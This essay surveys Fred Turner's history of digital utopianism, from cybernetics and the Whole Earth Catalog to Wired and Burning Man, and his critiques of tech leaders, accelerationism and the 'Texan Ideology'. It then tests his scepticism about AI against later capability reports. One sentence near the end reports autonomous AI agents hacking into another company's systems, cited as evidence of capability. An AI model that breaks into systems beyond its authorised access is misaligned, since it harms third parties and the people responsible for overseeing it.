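# Fred Turner on Silicon Valley's countercultural roots and AI

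## Turner's history of digital utopianism

Fred Turner is a media historian at Stanford University who studies how new media have shaped American life since the Second World War. He worked as a freelance journalist for ten years before earning a doctorate in communication, and has taught at Stanford since 2003, according to the university's profile *Fred Turner*. His best-known subject is digital utopianism, the belief that networked computers will by themselves make people freer, more equal and better connected. He traced its origins in his 2006 book *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* and extended the history to artificial intelligence in Jasmine Sun's July 2025 podcast interview, *from counterculture to cyberculture (ft. fred turner)*.

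The book grew out of Turner's confusion at seeing veterans of the 1960s counterculture praise computers as tools of liberation. He had just written a study of how Americans remembered the Vietnam War, an era when computers stood for the Cold War state. When students marched for free speech at Berkeley in the winter of 1964, some punched the word "STRIKE" into blank computer cards and hung them around their necks, because they feared that the country's leaders were treating them as bits of data. In 1996 Turner moved from Boston to San Diego for graduate school and saw his first copy of *Wired*, a technology magazine in psychedelic pinks and greens. Among the veterans praising computers in it was Stewart Brand, a former member of the Merry Pranksters, the LSD-taking troupe around the novelist Ken Kesey. "I could not figure it out," Turner recalled in *From the Electronic Frontier to the Anthropocene*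 (2015), his conversation with Petar Jandrić.

Part of the answer is that computers had changed. By the 1990s they fitted on a desk and could exchange messages over a telephone line. Turner accepts this but thinks it explains little, because people need not see a small computer as "personal" or call a group of its users a community. In an office, the same machine can tie a worker more closely to the corporation. Somebody had to attach the utopian meaning to it, and most of the book is about who did so and where they got it.

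### Information, tools and two countercultures

The search leads back to the military research laboratories of the 1940s. Scientists, soldiers and engineers collaborated there across disciplines and ranks, in a looser and more entrepreneurial style than the later image of the grey Cold War bureaucracy suggests. From that setting came cybernetics, the science of control through communication. Its founder, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, treated machines, people and societies alike as information systems. Each part sends out signals, takes in feedback and corrects itself, so that order can arise without commands from the top. Wiener saw politics in this. His 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings* dealt with how a society could keep from becoming authoritarian, as Turner explained in Olivier Alexandre's interview *From Mass Media to the Digital Revolution* (2014). Young people who had grown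 up under the threat of nuclear war found the picture of the globe as one pattern of information deeply comforting. (Sun told Turner that she still hears people described as information flows by believers in artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

The architect Buckminster Fuller added a plan of action. As early as 1941 he was writing about a "comprehensive designer" who would take the products of mass industry and "valve" them down into everyday life, where individuals could use them for their own growth. Fuller's geodesic dome moved into everyday life in this way. He held the patent and first sold the dome to the American military as housing for radar, and it later became the communes' favourite dwelling.

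Turner's interviews pointed to two countercultures, although historians had told him there was only one, whose members marched against the war by day and took LSD at night. Turner told Sun that when he mentioned Brand to Todd Gitlin, a former leader of Students for a Democratic Society, Gitlin said "Ugh, that guy," and that Brand said the same on hearing Gitlin's name. Gitlin belonged to the New Left, which was centred in Berkeley and tried to change politics by forming parties, choosing leaders and holding news conferences. The other wing, which Turner named the New Communalists, gathered around the psychedelic scene in San Francisco and gave up on politics altogether.

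The writer Theodore Roszak, who popularized the word "counterculture", held that Cold War bureaucracy was rooted in a state of mind, the expert's detached outlook, and that political structure was secondary. On this view, marches and elections could not solve the problem, but something that altered consciousness might. *Where the Counterculture Met the New Economy* (Turner, 2005) describes how people who reasoned roughly this way, and who hated bombs and mainframes, came to put their hopes in stereos, light shows and LSD. These small technologies gave them a feeling of union with others, and they went to the countryside to build a society on that feeling.

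Turner told Sun that, by his estimate, between 750,000 and a million Americans entered communal living between 1966 and 1973, the largest wave of commune-building in the country's history. The figure is rough. In his 2006 book he writes only of "tens of thousands" who set out to establish communes between 1967 and 1970, though founders are fewer than residents. His 2005 article cites historians and sociologists who put the number of new communes at 2,000 to 6,000 in the seven years after 1965, against some 600 in the previous two centuries. Even the lowest estimate of people divided by the highest estimate of communes gives 125 members per commune, which is plausible only if many members stayed briefly. The wave was still clearly large, and Brand was publishing for the people in it.

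### The Whole Earth Catalog as a network forum

In the spring of 1968 Brand had just inherited $100,000 in stock, and he noticed that his friends were leaving the city. He thought of L.L.Bean's mail-order catalog of outdoor goods and wondered what a similar catalog for commune builders would contain. The first *Whole Earth Catalog* had 61 pages and listed 133 items, including a one-man sawmill and a $4,900 Hewlett-Packard desktop calculator. Each entry gave a short review, usually by Brand or a reader, along with the price and directions for getting the item, which the catalog did not sell itself. Over four years the catalog grew past 400 pages and sold more than 1.5 million copies.

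On the inside cover Brand wrote, "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." He went on to complain that power exercised at a distance, through government, big business, schools and churches, had done gross harm, and he promised tools for an "intimate, personal power" that would let individuals educate themselves and shape their surroundings. Turner interprets the line in light of its time, when nuclear weapons had given humanity the power to destroy the earth, and cheap air travel and cars had recently extended what an ordinary person could do. In his reading, Brand was inviting readers to use some of that capacity to become gods of their own small worlds.

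Turner was most surprised by how little of the catalog would have helped anyone farm. He counted the types of objects in it and found that about 80% were books, including Wiener's *Cybernetics*. He concludes that the turn from physical tools to information had happened well before most of these people touched a computer. The percentage alone is not enough to support that conclusion, because manuals on building or growing things are also books, and the catalog had whole categories for land use and craft. Better evidence is that the catalog listed these manuals alongside a treatise on control systems and an expensive calculator, which a reader going back to the land to dig had no obvious need for.

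The catalog also made its readers visible to one another. Turner calls it a "network forum", his term for a publication, meeting or digital system where members of separate communities can meet, collaborate and come to imagine themselves as one community. He built the term from two concepts in the study of science. A "boundary object", such as a museum's map, lets specialists from different fields work together while remaining in their own fields. A "trading zone", such as a physics laboratory, is where such groups develop a common working language. A network forum serves both functions, and new networks form within it.

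In the catalog, Brand printed letters from high-technology researchers beside first-hand reports from rural hippies. This juxtaposition let commune dwellers see their ambitions as similar to the country's technical achievements, and let engineers think of their circuits as tools for transforming consciousness. Both groups took the new vocabulary back to their own communities. Brand and his writers also gained unusual authority, because they were reporting on communities they had assembled themselves.

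Most of the communes fell apart within about a year. Turner thinks they failed because their members relied on a shared mindset to make rules unnecessary. They still had to divide up money, food and work, and without explicit principles for doing so they fell back on charisma and the habits they had brought from the suburbs. In the *Reimagining the Internet* episode *The Real Silicon Valley, with Fred Turner*, he said he had expected open, relaxed places, but former members, with few exceptions, described white, conventionally heterosexual communities in which powerful, charismatic men took charge. In *Don’t Be Evil*, a 2017 interview with the magazine *Logic*, he ranked many of the communes among the most racially segregated and authoritarian spaces he had ever examined. These judgments come from interviews and from the communes he studied, not from a survey of the thousands that existed.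 They matter to his larger argument because he sees the same pattern wherever people try to replace institutions with connection and good feeling.

### From the WELL to *Wired*

By the early 1980s, Brand and many of his generation needed work. Their revolution had failed, and the computer industry was growing around them in Northern California. The programmers could offer jobs and machines but had little glamour, which the former hippies could supply. The two groups mixed at a Hackers' Conference that Brand and his colleagues staged in 1984. Computers became "the new LSD", a phrase Turner attributes to Brand.

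The next network forum, the Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link, or WELL, opened in 1985. It was a text-only system that people reached by telephone modem. Larry Brilliant, a former commune resident who sold computer conferencing systems, wanted to put the catalog's entries online as topics for discussion, but Brand preferred to let users start their own. The WELL charged eight dollars for a subscription and two dollars an hour, when other systems charged twenty-five an hour. Its managers intervened as little as they could. In the first six years they removed a member only three times, and each time they let the person return. Brand's most consequential decision was to give journalists free accounts, and reporters from the *New York Times*, *Time* and the *Wall Street Journal* joined. Through them and the writer Howard Rheingold, who made "virtual community" a common phrase, the WELL shaped what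 the public expected of networks, even though it began with only several hundred users.

The WELL was also useful for getting work. Turner points out that Bay Area engineers and writers were moving into freelance and short-term jobs at the time, and that they heard about these jobs through acquaintances. Friendly conversation on the WELL often doubled as professional networking. The ideal of a community without hierarchy therefore suited people whose employers no longer promised them security, which helps explain why the ideal outlived the communes.

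Brand and his associates then took the ideal to corporations. They created the Global Business Network, a consultancy whose clients included Royal Dutch Shell, and in 1993 members of the same circle helped start *Wired*. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of Brand's *Whole Earth Review*, became the new magazine's executive editor. He presented the world as a set of interlocking information systems that were wearing away the bureaucracies of the industrial age. Politicians who wanted to deregulate the economy could easily agree with this view, and *Wired* put one of them, the Republican congressman Newt Gingrich, on its cover. Gingrich despised the drugs and free love of the 1960s, but he shared the New Communalists' enthusiasm for building businesses, their trust in elites with powerful technology and their dislike of traditional government. Turner adds that more than a few politicians on the right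 coveted Brand's "hip credibility". In the 1990s, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron named this mixture of hippie spirit and free enterprise the Californian Ideology.

### The wartime half of the story

After finishing the book, Turner was still bothered that the hippies of 1968 were reading so many thinkers from the 1940s. He went back to find out why, and wrote *The Democratic Surround* (2013). It opens with the fear, widespread among American intellectuals in the 1930s, that mass media had helped to turn Germans into fascists. They worried that a single voice addressing millions could prepare people for dictatorship, and America had such voices too. The antisemitic broadcasts of the priest Father Coughlin had some 3.5 million regular listeners by 1938. In 1941 the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson joined other social scientists in the Committee for National Morale. They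 wanted propaganda that would unite the country without producing an obedient crowd. Their solution was to surround people with many images at once, so that each person had to choose what to look at and make sense of it in the company of others. They hoped this practice would form a "democratic personality" that was tolerant, anti-racist and able to cooperate without giving up its independence. Refugee artists from the Bauhaus, the German school of design, knew how to build these environments. The composer John Cage, who taught for a year at their new school in Chicago, took the approach into the New York art world and from there towards the counterculture.

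*The Democratic Surround* covers the earlier half of the history. Mead and Bateson attended the first meetings on cybernetics, so the field included from the start the hope for a society of free individuals who govern themselves by communicating. The multimedia shows of the 1960s descended from wartime propaganda. In a 2014 interview with Henry Jenkins, also titled *The Democratic Surround*, Turner said that much was lost between the generations. The wartime thinkers had wanted racial and sexual equality and had expected the state and the universities to help bring it about. The New Communalists kept the emphasis on self-expression but dropped most of the politics. The older vision also had a controlling side. At the American exhibition in Moscow in 1959, guides reported to the US Information Agency each evening on their conversations with visitors, and a computer that answered questions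 about America also stored what people had asked.

### Two corrections

Turner told *Reimagining the Internet* that he meant *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* to show that "the tech world of the 1940s brought us hippies", who then made respectable a spread of computing that was already under way. Many readers took the book to show the reverse, that hippies gave the world the internet. Turner's phrase is too sweeping, since in 2005 he had himself listed beat poetry, Zen Buddhism and psychedelic drugs among the movement's sources. But it is well supported as a claim about Brand's circle, whose reading and housing came in good part from military research, as did their belief that information could hold a society together.

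Turner also disputes the familiar story, which Sun put to him, that an idealistic, anti-authoritarian cyberculture was taken over by business and the libertarian right. He calls the habit of imagining a pure beginning that bad forces then spoil "the Bambi Syndrome". Brand modelled his first major project on a shopping catalog. He and his friend Paul Hawken, who founded a garden-supply company, believed that business was by far the best way to change society. The catalog made its money in large part by selling readers one another's suggestions and reviews, and the WELL later did the same with its members' conversation. On this account, *Wired* and Gingrich did not capture the movement, because they wanted something it had offered from the start.

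The argument is persuasive for the New Communalists but explains little about the New Left, whose members had other aims. Turner also accepts more of the familiar version than the Bambi joke implies. He grants in the 2006 book that there is "some truth" in it, and in 2017 he told *Logic* that Apple had "co-opted" emblems of the counterculture. A company can use a movement's symbols cynically even if the movement did not oppose commerce.

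### Burning Man

Turner's clearest case of the old ideals at work inside technology firms is Burning Man. The festival began in 1986, when two friends burned a wooden figure on a San Francisco beach, and moved to the Nevada desert in the early 1990s. Turner discovered the connection in the lobby of a Google building, where he saw about two dozen photographs of desert sculptures and fireworks. Google's founders had put the festival's logo on their home page in 1999 to tell users that they and most of their staff would be away. In 2001 they hired Eric Schmidt as chief executive, partly because he too had attended.

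For *Burning Man at Google* (2009), Turner interviewed 25 long-time participants and spent four days at the festival in each of two years. He argues that Burning Man provides a "cultural infrastructure" for the tech industry. Participants form teams, build something difficult, show it to their peers, earn a reputation and disband, which is also how engineers in Silicon Valley develop products. Google gave engineers a fifth of their working time for their own projects and encouraged them to see their work as a service to the world. At Burning Man, however, nobody works for a client. One group of engineers, the Mad Scientists, ran almost $20,000 over budget on a ring of lights and paid the difference themselves. A software engineer said that his work at Burning Man had more meaning than his work "in the real world".

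Turner compares the festival to the Protestant church in a factory town, where workers heard on Sundays that their labour had a higher purpose. The comparison fits the people he interviewed, many of whom he chose for their ties to Silicon Valley. Nobody has kept statistics on where the festival's participants work, so he cannot show how far it holds for the rest. But some links between the festival and Silicon Valley firms were quite direct. In 2006 a group of long-time participants, one of whom expected Google to "use our piece of desert as a Petri dish", began working without pay with the Google Earth team to build a virtual model of the festival city. They hoped that fellow campers would develop new tools for it.

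## How Turner explains the ideologies of today's technology leaders

### The denial of the body

The AGI believers who tell Sun that people are information flows conclude that a machine given all of that information would be as intelligent as a person. If a sceptic objected that a cook knows things no recipe contains, they would answer that cameras and sensors could record the cook at work.

Turner replied that these utopias depend on ignoring how bodies work. At 64, he said, he could not download his consciousness fast enough to stop arthritis. He gave Sun two reasons why technologists forget about bodies so easily. The first is that people tend to describe themselves in terms of the newest machines. The historian Anson Rabinbach showed that people in the factory age began to think of themselves as human motors, and Turner traces the habit of calling food "fuel" to that time. Someone who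 writes code for hours and knows many friends only on a screen has similar reason to feel like a stream of bits. The second reason is social position. Turner can walk through an airport in Shanghai without drawing attention, and he thinks a traveller of a different colour or shape might not be able to. The mostly white and college-educated commune members of the 1960s imagined a world open to everyone partly because it had been open to them. A 1969 issue of the *Whole Earth Catalog* told readers how to buy used military clothing, which pained Turner, who had spent years interviewing combat veterans.

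Turner's main example of what is lost when people become information is dating. For twenty years he has asked students in his Stanford course how they would ask out a fellow student. At first, more than 90% said they would do it in person or by phone. Now they all text, and many use apps, although thousands of people their own age live around them. He argues that a profile makes people filter themselves in the platform's terms and leaves out the qualities a long relationship depends on. Sun had noticed this on Hinge, a dating app that asked for her height, age, school and job, along with three photographs and three short answers. After looking through hundreds of profiles, she found herself sorting men by height and university, which she had never cared about before. Turner thinks political argument online suffers in the same way. He is a liberal who fishes and canoes with conservative neighbours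 in Maine, and he expects they would shout at one another on Facebook.

The Hinge example proves less than Turner wants. Hinge leaves out most of what could be known about a person, so the example shows that thin descriptions mislead. AGI believers could agree with that, since they propose to record far more. Their claim is also about intelligence, while Turner's is about what people need from one another. A machine might match the cook's skill, for example, without showing how a society should treat cooks.

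Some AI leaders also draw on bodily experience. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early cancer. He hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He may be too optimistic, but he does not ignore illness. Turner's criticism is stronger when it concerns unequal treatment, because developing a cure does not determine who will receive it.

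### The company as a model for the state

Turner argues that today's executives, like the New Communalists, trust business and technology more than politics. The difference he sees is money, and he dates that change to about 2006 to 2008, with the rise of social media and of what the scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism, the business of recording what people do and profiting from the data.

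When Turner visited Google News, employees told him that the company's rule was not to be evil. He asked them what was good, then, and they said that providing information was good and Google did that. When he asked whether this meant that "what's good for Google is good for the world", they said of course. By this reasoning, people use the product, so it must be good for them, and the profits confirm that the company is doing right. A regulator who gets in the way then appears to be obstructing a public benefit, which gives the founder a moral excuse for keeping regulators out.

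Turner's example of a founder protecting his position is Mark Zuckerberg. Facebook has two classes of shares, one with ten votes per share and the other with one. Zuckerberg holds most of the ten-vote shares, so he can outvote all the other owners although he owns only a minority of the company. Turner told Sun that Facebook's stock structure is a dictatorship, whether or not Zuckerberg chooses to act like a dictator. He says the same of Jeff Bezos at Amazon and the leadership of Google, but the description fits them less well. Amazon gave Bezos no shares with extra votes, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is an employee whom the founders can outvote.

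Leaders in this position see the world through systems that appear to map all of it, and Turner thinks they have come to feel "as gods" in Brand's sense. To them, a government that has to serve people of every class and ability looks slow and wasteful. He calls the result "techno-fascism", though he knows many people find the word too extreme. He claims that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Pichai imagine a society run on the same terms as their companies. Mussolini, he points out, also promised smooth efficiency and expected the messy problems to drop away. Turner thinks politics exists to deal with those problems, because it distributes resources among groups that compete for them. A cotton plantation was also efficient to someone who measured it by money and did not have to work in the field.

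The best evidence for this reading comes from the writer Curtis Yarvin. The Chicago Booth podcast episode *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* recounts that he wants to replace American democracy with a monarchy run by a chief executive, and that in 2012 he proposed a plan called RAGE, for "Retire All Government Employees". It traces his influence partly through Thiel. Turner has nothing as explicit from Bezos or Pichai, and infers what they want for society from how they run their firms.

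Adrian Daub, another Stanford professor, focuses on a smaller group in Straight White American Jesus' *Governing Without Accountability* (2026). He argues that billionaires including Musk, Thiel and Marc Andreessen moved right in a backlash against the MeToo movement and the social pressures that followed the pandemic, while the wider technology world did not. The timing supports Daub's account. Facebook had two classes of shares for years before its founder visibly turned to the right, so that structure alone cannot explain the turn. In *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*, Roberto González, an anthropologist who draws on Turner's history, attributes much of the Valley's support for Donald Trump to opportunism, appeasement or fear, although he too finds older roots for it. Executives who support Trump out of opportunism or fear may have no theory of the state.

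The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh uses the word "technofascism" broadly in *Technofascism* (2026), for forms of control, organization and ideology that resemble those of historical fascism. Turner's argument about companies covers only part of this. Historical fascism also had a mass party, aggressive nationalism and street violence, which a company running a search engine does not. When Turner warns of violence, he points to the government, particularly to masked officers seizing people in American streets. His term is therefore more convincing as a name for an alliance between executives who want to be free of politics and a government willing to use force than as a description of how Google works.

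One objection Sun raised on the industry's behalf was that nobody forces people to use Facebook, buy cryptocurrency or talk to an AI girlfriend, so their choosing to do so suggests that these things are good for them. Turner answered that this misunderstands compulsion. No rule requires a student to join a dating app, but once everyone else has joined, a student who stays off it is at a disadvantage. Turner could stop using email, but then he could hardly do his job. He also said that people choose from what is on offer. The advertisements of his youth showed slim white women, and by the age of about 25 or 30 he took this for the definition of beauty. It took him ten or fifteen years to unlearn it. Sun added that people have preferences about their preferences. For example, someone who reaches for the fries tonight may not want to be a person who always does.

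These replies show that a purchase is poor evidence of what is good for the buyer, but they don't show who would judge better, which a defender of markets will ask. Turner suggests that companies should serve the public first, as he believes they once did. He has read Ford Foundation reports from 1951 and 1952 in which the heads of car companies said they did business for the good of America. By his account, they then earned only ten or fifteen times as much as assembly-line workers. The pay gap is relevant evidence, but the executives' description of their own motives is much weaker, since Turner refuses to accept the same kind of statement from Google. The Google loop also has a close precedent from half a century before surveillance capitalism. In 1953 Charles Wilson, the former head of General Motors, told senators he had long thought that what was good for the country was good for General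 Motors, "and vice versa".

The other objection was that Turner treats politics as a fight over fixed resources, when technology can create more. Sun gave the example of housing, where building many more homes would do more good than dividing up the existing ones. Turner said he was in favour of abundance. But he argued that some people try to take more of whatever there is and use it to build power, which is why the American founders created checks and balances. Even the poor now live far better than most people did in the Middle Ages, he said, yet those at the top still live entirely different lives from everyone else. This is a good answer to the claim that growth makes distribution unnecessary, but it does not quite address the housing example. More supply can help poorer tenants without redistribution, though somebody still has to win the political fight over permission to build.

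### Accelerationism

Accelerationism follows naturally from the belief that regulators and voters only slow things down. It is the view that technological change, and often capitalism with it, should be sped up to reach a better future. Turner first wrote about it when its best-known advocates were on the left. In *On Accelerationism* (2016), he reviewed three books, the most important of which was *Inventing the Future* by the British theorists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams.

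Srnicek and Williams thought the left had wasted decades on what they called "folk politics", meaning local action, consensus and a dislike of hierarchy. Occupy Wall Street gave its participants a feeling of power and changed how people talked about inequality, but it left few institutions behind. The free-market right had done better, because economists around Friedrich Hayek had spent decades developing ideas that applied to everything from the single entrepreneur to the whole economy. Srnicek and Williams wanted the left to copy this method. They called for full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income for everyone. They also admired Cybersyn, a computer system that Salvador Allende's government in Chile partly built in the early 1970s to manage the economy from a control room.

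Turner agreed with much of the book's criticism of folk politics and liked the basic income, but he objected that its plan would give power to whoever ran the new control room. Everyone else might end up like Uber drivers, able to communicate with the centre only through the data their work produced. He also recognised a 1960s idea in the book's claim that wage labour suppresses people's authentic selves, which the communes had tried to live by.

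Another of the books, *Malign Velocities* by Benjamin Noys, gave a darker history of accelerationism, a word Noys is widely credited with coining in 2010. He traced the attitude back to the Italian Futurists, artists who worshipped speed and cars before the First World War and later sympathized with Fascism. He then followed it to Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick who in the 1990s welcomed the internet as a way to leave politics behind. Turner summed up Noys's verdict as "a steep dive down a nihilist rabbit hole".

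When Sun reminded Turner of the phrase nine years later, he had come to hold the view himself. He told her that the nihilism in accelerationism goes "all the way down", because people who love their embodied lives do not strain to leave them for somewhere else. In 2016 he had treated accelerationism as a set of theories with authors and a lineage, but in 2025 he described it as an attitude that accompanies every major new technology, from the cotton gin and the steam engine to electric light. In his account, people close to the technology glimpse a better world and want to reach it sooner. The attitude also suits their interests, because the people who make the technology make the money. Those who hold it always assume that history has a destination, which is God for Kevin Kelly, the singularity for others, and simply a better society for others still.

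The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" fits this description closely. Andreessen declares his belief in accelerationism by name and warns that slowing AI down will cost lives. His firm invests in technology companies, so he has a financial interest in the argument. The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Land, as the blog Third Bit (2026) points out. The list also includes Filippo Marinetti, who founded Italian Futurism, as well as Buckminster Fuller and Kelly, so it draws on both the Futurist and the countercultural lineages that Turner describes. Andreessen denies that he is a utopian, but he does so under the heading "Not Utopia, But Close Enough", which still suggests an ideal society he wants to reach.

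Anthropic is a harder case. In an essay of November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The delay runs from November to January and is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones.

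A company that only wanted to go faster would do neither. But the delay has little effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the median setback to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Most progress continues because research goes on while the training run is delayed. The 14-day wait would matter more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, then in the model full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

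Some observers also doubt the motive. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one training run and would have paused before the next anyway. When the company raised the idea of a global brake earlier in 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, does call stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He is also open about the commercial value of caution, writing that new recruits often choose Anthropic for its responsible practices and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Turner associates profit with speed, but caution can evidently be profitable too.

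Still, the change is more than public relations, because it extends well beyond one company. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls Sam Altman of OpenAI a leading proponent of acceleration, yet he said that the industry might have to pace itself to give society time. In his 2025 account, Turner does not anticipate people who build a technology, profit from it and ask for a way to slow it down. His point about destinations holds up better. Amodei has changed his mind about speed and writes of the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", but he still expects the journey to end in cures and abundance.

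As an alternative, Turner told Sun that people should work with others unlike themselves to improve their local world, and that "if enough people do that, the whole thing gets better". This is close to the folk politics that he had agreed, in 2016, could not produce lasting structures. He insists on institutions and trust built over time, which Occupy mostly lacked, but he has not explained how local work would restrain a company that operates everywhere.

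### The Texan Ideology

Later in 2025, Turner argued that part of the technology industry was adopting a new set of beliefs as it moved to Texas. He made the argument in "The Texan Ideology", an essay in The Baffler (2025) whose title answers Barbrook and Cameron's "The Californian Ideology" of thirty years earlier. The essay begins at Tesla's Gigafactory outside Austin, a single enormous building on 2,500 acres, unlike the campuses of Google and Apple. In the opening that appears in RealClearBooks' *The Texan Ideology* (2026), Turner compares the building to a walled fortress.

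In the long extracts published in (Roughly) Daily, Turner links each ideology to a stage of the technology business. In the 1990s companies were building the global network, and the hippie belief that all people are connected gave that work a purpose. Now that the network exists, companies make their money by turning the data people generate into patterns they can sell. Turner regards this as extraction, the oldest form of capitalism. Texas has two centuries of experience with extraction, from cattle and slave-picked cotton to oil, and a tradition of treating the strong-willed men who wrestle wealth from the land as heroes.

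The religion changed along with the business. Californian spirituality was loose, and its followers thought churchgoing hopelessly old-fashioned. The Texan version comes from the conservative Protestantism of the preacher Billy Graham, who filled the Cotton Bowl with 75,000 people in 1953. Turner argues that it puts venerating exceptional men as saints ahead of caring for the poor, and so leads to "private compounds, not soup kitchens". Musk now calls himself a "cultural Christian". Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, moved his free-market think tank to Texas and helped start the University of Austin, which teaches the Western canon.

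Musk and Lonsdale are odd examples of a religious revival, since Musk says he does not go to church and Lonsdale is Jewish and speaks of "Judeo-Christian" values. Turner's evidence shows entrepreneurs who find Christianity useful to a social order they already want, but it doesn't show that Texan faith has changed them. The link with extraction has a similar gap. By Turner's own account, the trade in personal data grew up at Google and Facebook in California, so companies did not need Texas for it. Lighter regulation could explain much of the migration without any new ideology. *Fred Turner on Countercultures, Cybercultures, and Californian and Texan Ideologies*, a New Books Network podcast he recorded in April 2025, also describes the migration as "perhaps only brief".

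Historians of California and Texas would also question such a neat division. Darren Dochuk, who studies religion and oil, describes in Arc a fiercely free-market "wildcat Christianity" among independent oilmen in both states at the start of the twentieth century. Zahra (2026), in *Texas’s DNA Doesn’t Run As Red*, reports on David Griscom's *The Myth of Red Texas*, which rejects the idea that Texas is inherently conservative.

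Turner concedes that the two ideologies may have more in common than people think, since the Californian one also failed to produce an equal society. He imagines Texans voting out their present leaders if schools and housing get bad enough. He also sees the new ideology spreading west. In February 2025 the *Stanford Review*, a student publication that Thiel co-founded, published an essay praising manifest destiny, the nineteenth-century doctrine that Americans were meant to expand across the continent. The students cited the wildcatters of the Texas oil boom as a reason to deregulate industry and to conquer Greenland and Mars.

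## Turner's claim that AI matters less than its makers say

In July 2025 Turner told Sun that "AI is a whole lot less important than people think it is." He said he would hold that view until AI became "a lot more effective than it is", but admitted that he could not tell whether he was just in denial. He used AI regularly and did not mean that it was useless. When Sun asked whether he thought AI was a less radical new medium than the internet, he agreed and described it as an extension of search and, to some degree, of social media.

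### Old alarms and the "middle mind"

One of Turner's reasons is that he has heard such predictions before. In the early 1960s, people were terrified that automation would leave whole generations without work, and schools of thought formed about how those generations would spend their time. Turner said they found things to do. In the 1990s, enthusiasts for virtual community expected volunteers collaborating online to make factories unnecessary, and that did not happen either. He partly blames academics for that episode. In CAPTivated's *The Personalized Public Sphere with Fred Turner*, a podcast recorded about a week after The Baffler published "The Texan Ideology" in late 2025, he said that many media theorists had believed the utopian story. He added that scholars need to keep their distance from Silicon Valley's money if they are to call out nonsense when they see it.

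These precedents show that forecasters were wrong about what a technology would do, but not that the technology was unimportant. Factories survived the internet, but by Turner's own account online platforms changed how his students date and made a handful of founders powerful enough to endanger democracy. He even told Sun that media technology may never have changed more radically than it is changing now.

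His other reason is that a language model learns from an enormous amount of text by many different people and, he thinks, absorbs a kind of "middle mind" from them. When he gives it his own writing, it returns a version suited to *Time* magazine or an eighth-grade reader, which he finds very useful. But he would not use it to dig through historical records or interpret a text from the past. He once tried to ban language models from his classes, until a student told him that he sounded like the professors who used to complain about Wikipedia. Turner conceded the point and said that AI was about as good as Wikipedia, or "about 70% good". The figure is a teacher's rough impression, and he did not say what it was 70% of.

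By the time of the CAPTivated recording, Turner credited AI with more than simplifying his prose. He said it could be very good at developing drugs, solving some computational problems and writing some kinds of code, but he still called general intelligence "a fantasy". He argued that nobody specifies what it is, just as the internet's promoters in the 1990s never specified what connecting everyone would mean. In his view, this vagueness helps companies because an undefined goal can justify anything. He would rather have institutions decide where a particular tool might serve their purposes. He had just been to a conference in France where about 2,000 people, most of them civic leaders, were trying to do that.

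Turner neither repeated nor withdrew his July claim, but he did call for the government to regulate AI companies as it had once regulated oil companies and made carmakers fit seat belts. The comparison with oil companies implies that AI is a major industry. But Turner worries about the firms' power and the resources they extract, and he can worry about both without thinking the software especially clever.

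### What AI has become able to do

General intelligence has no agreed definition, but researchers can measure what existing models do, and by those measures AI has improved greatly since Turner spoke to Sun. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates how long tasks would take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software tasks, the length has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

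Mathematics is a harder test of the "middle mind", because nobody's writing contains the solution to an open problem. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), its research system was running an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. A machine that could only restate the average of existing writing would not have found the proof.

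The comparison with search is also less convincing now. A search engine returns results and leaves the next step to the user. Barrett (2026) recalls in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* that in July 2026 swarms of autonomous agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems.

Turner's doubts about AI in research have better support. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They had trouble identifying the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

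Those are serious weaknesses in a historian. Someone reading the *Whole Earth Catalog* has to notice that a catalog for farmers consists mostly of books, and then see why that matters. A proof checker certified the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, and METR's longest tasks have answers that can be checked, but an interpretation of the catalog can't be confirmed that way. Neither METR nor Epoch set out to test archival work, so Turner may still be right about his own field.

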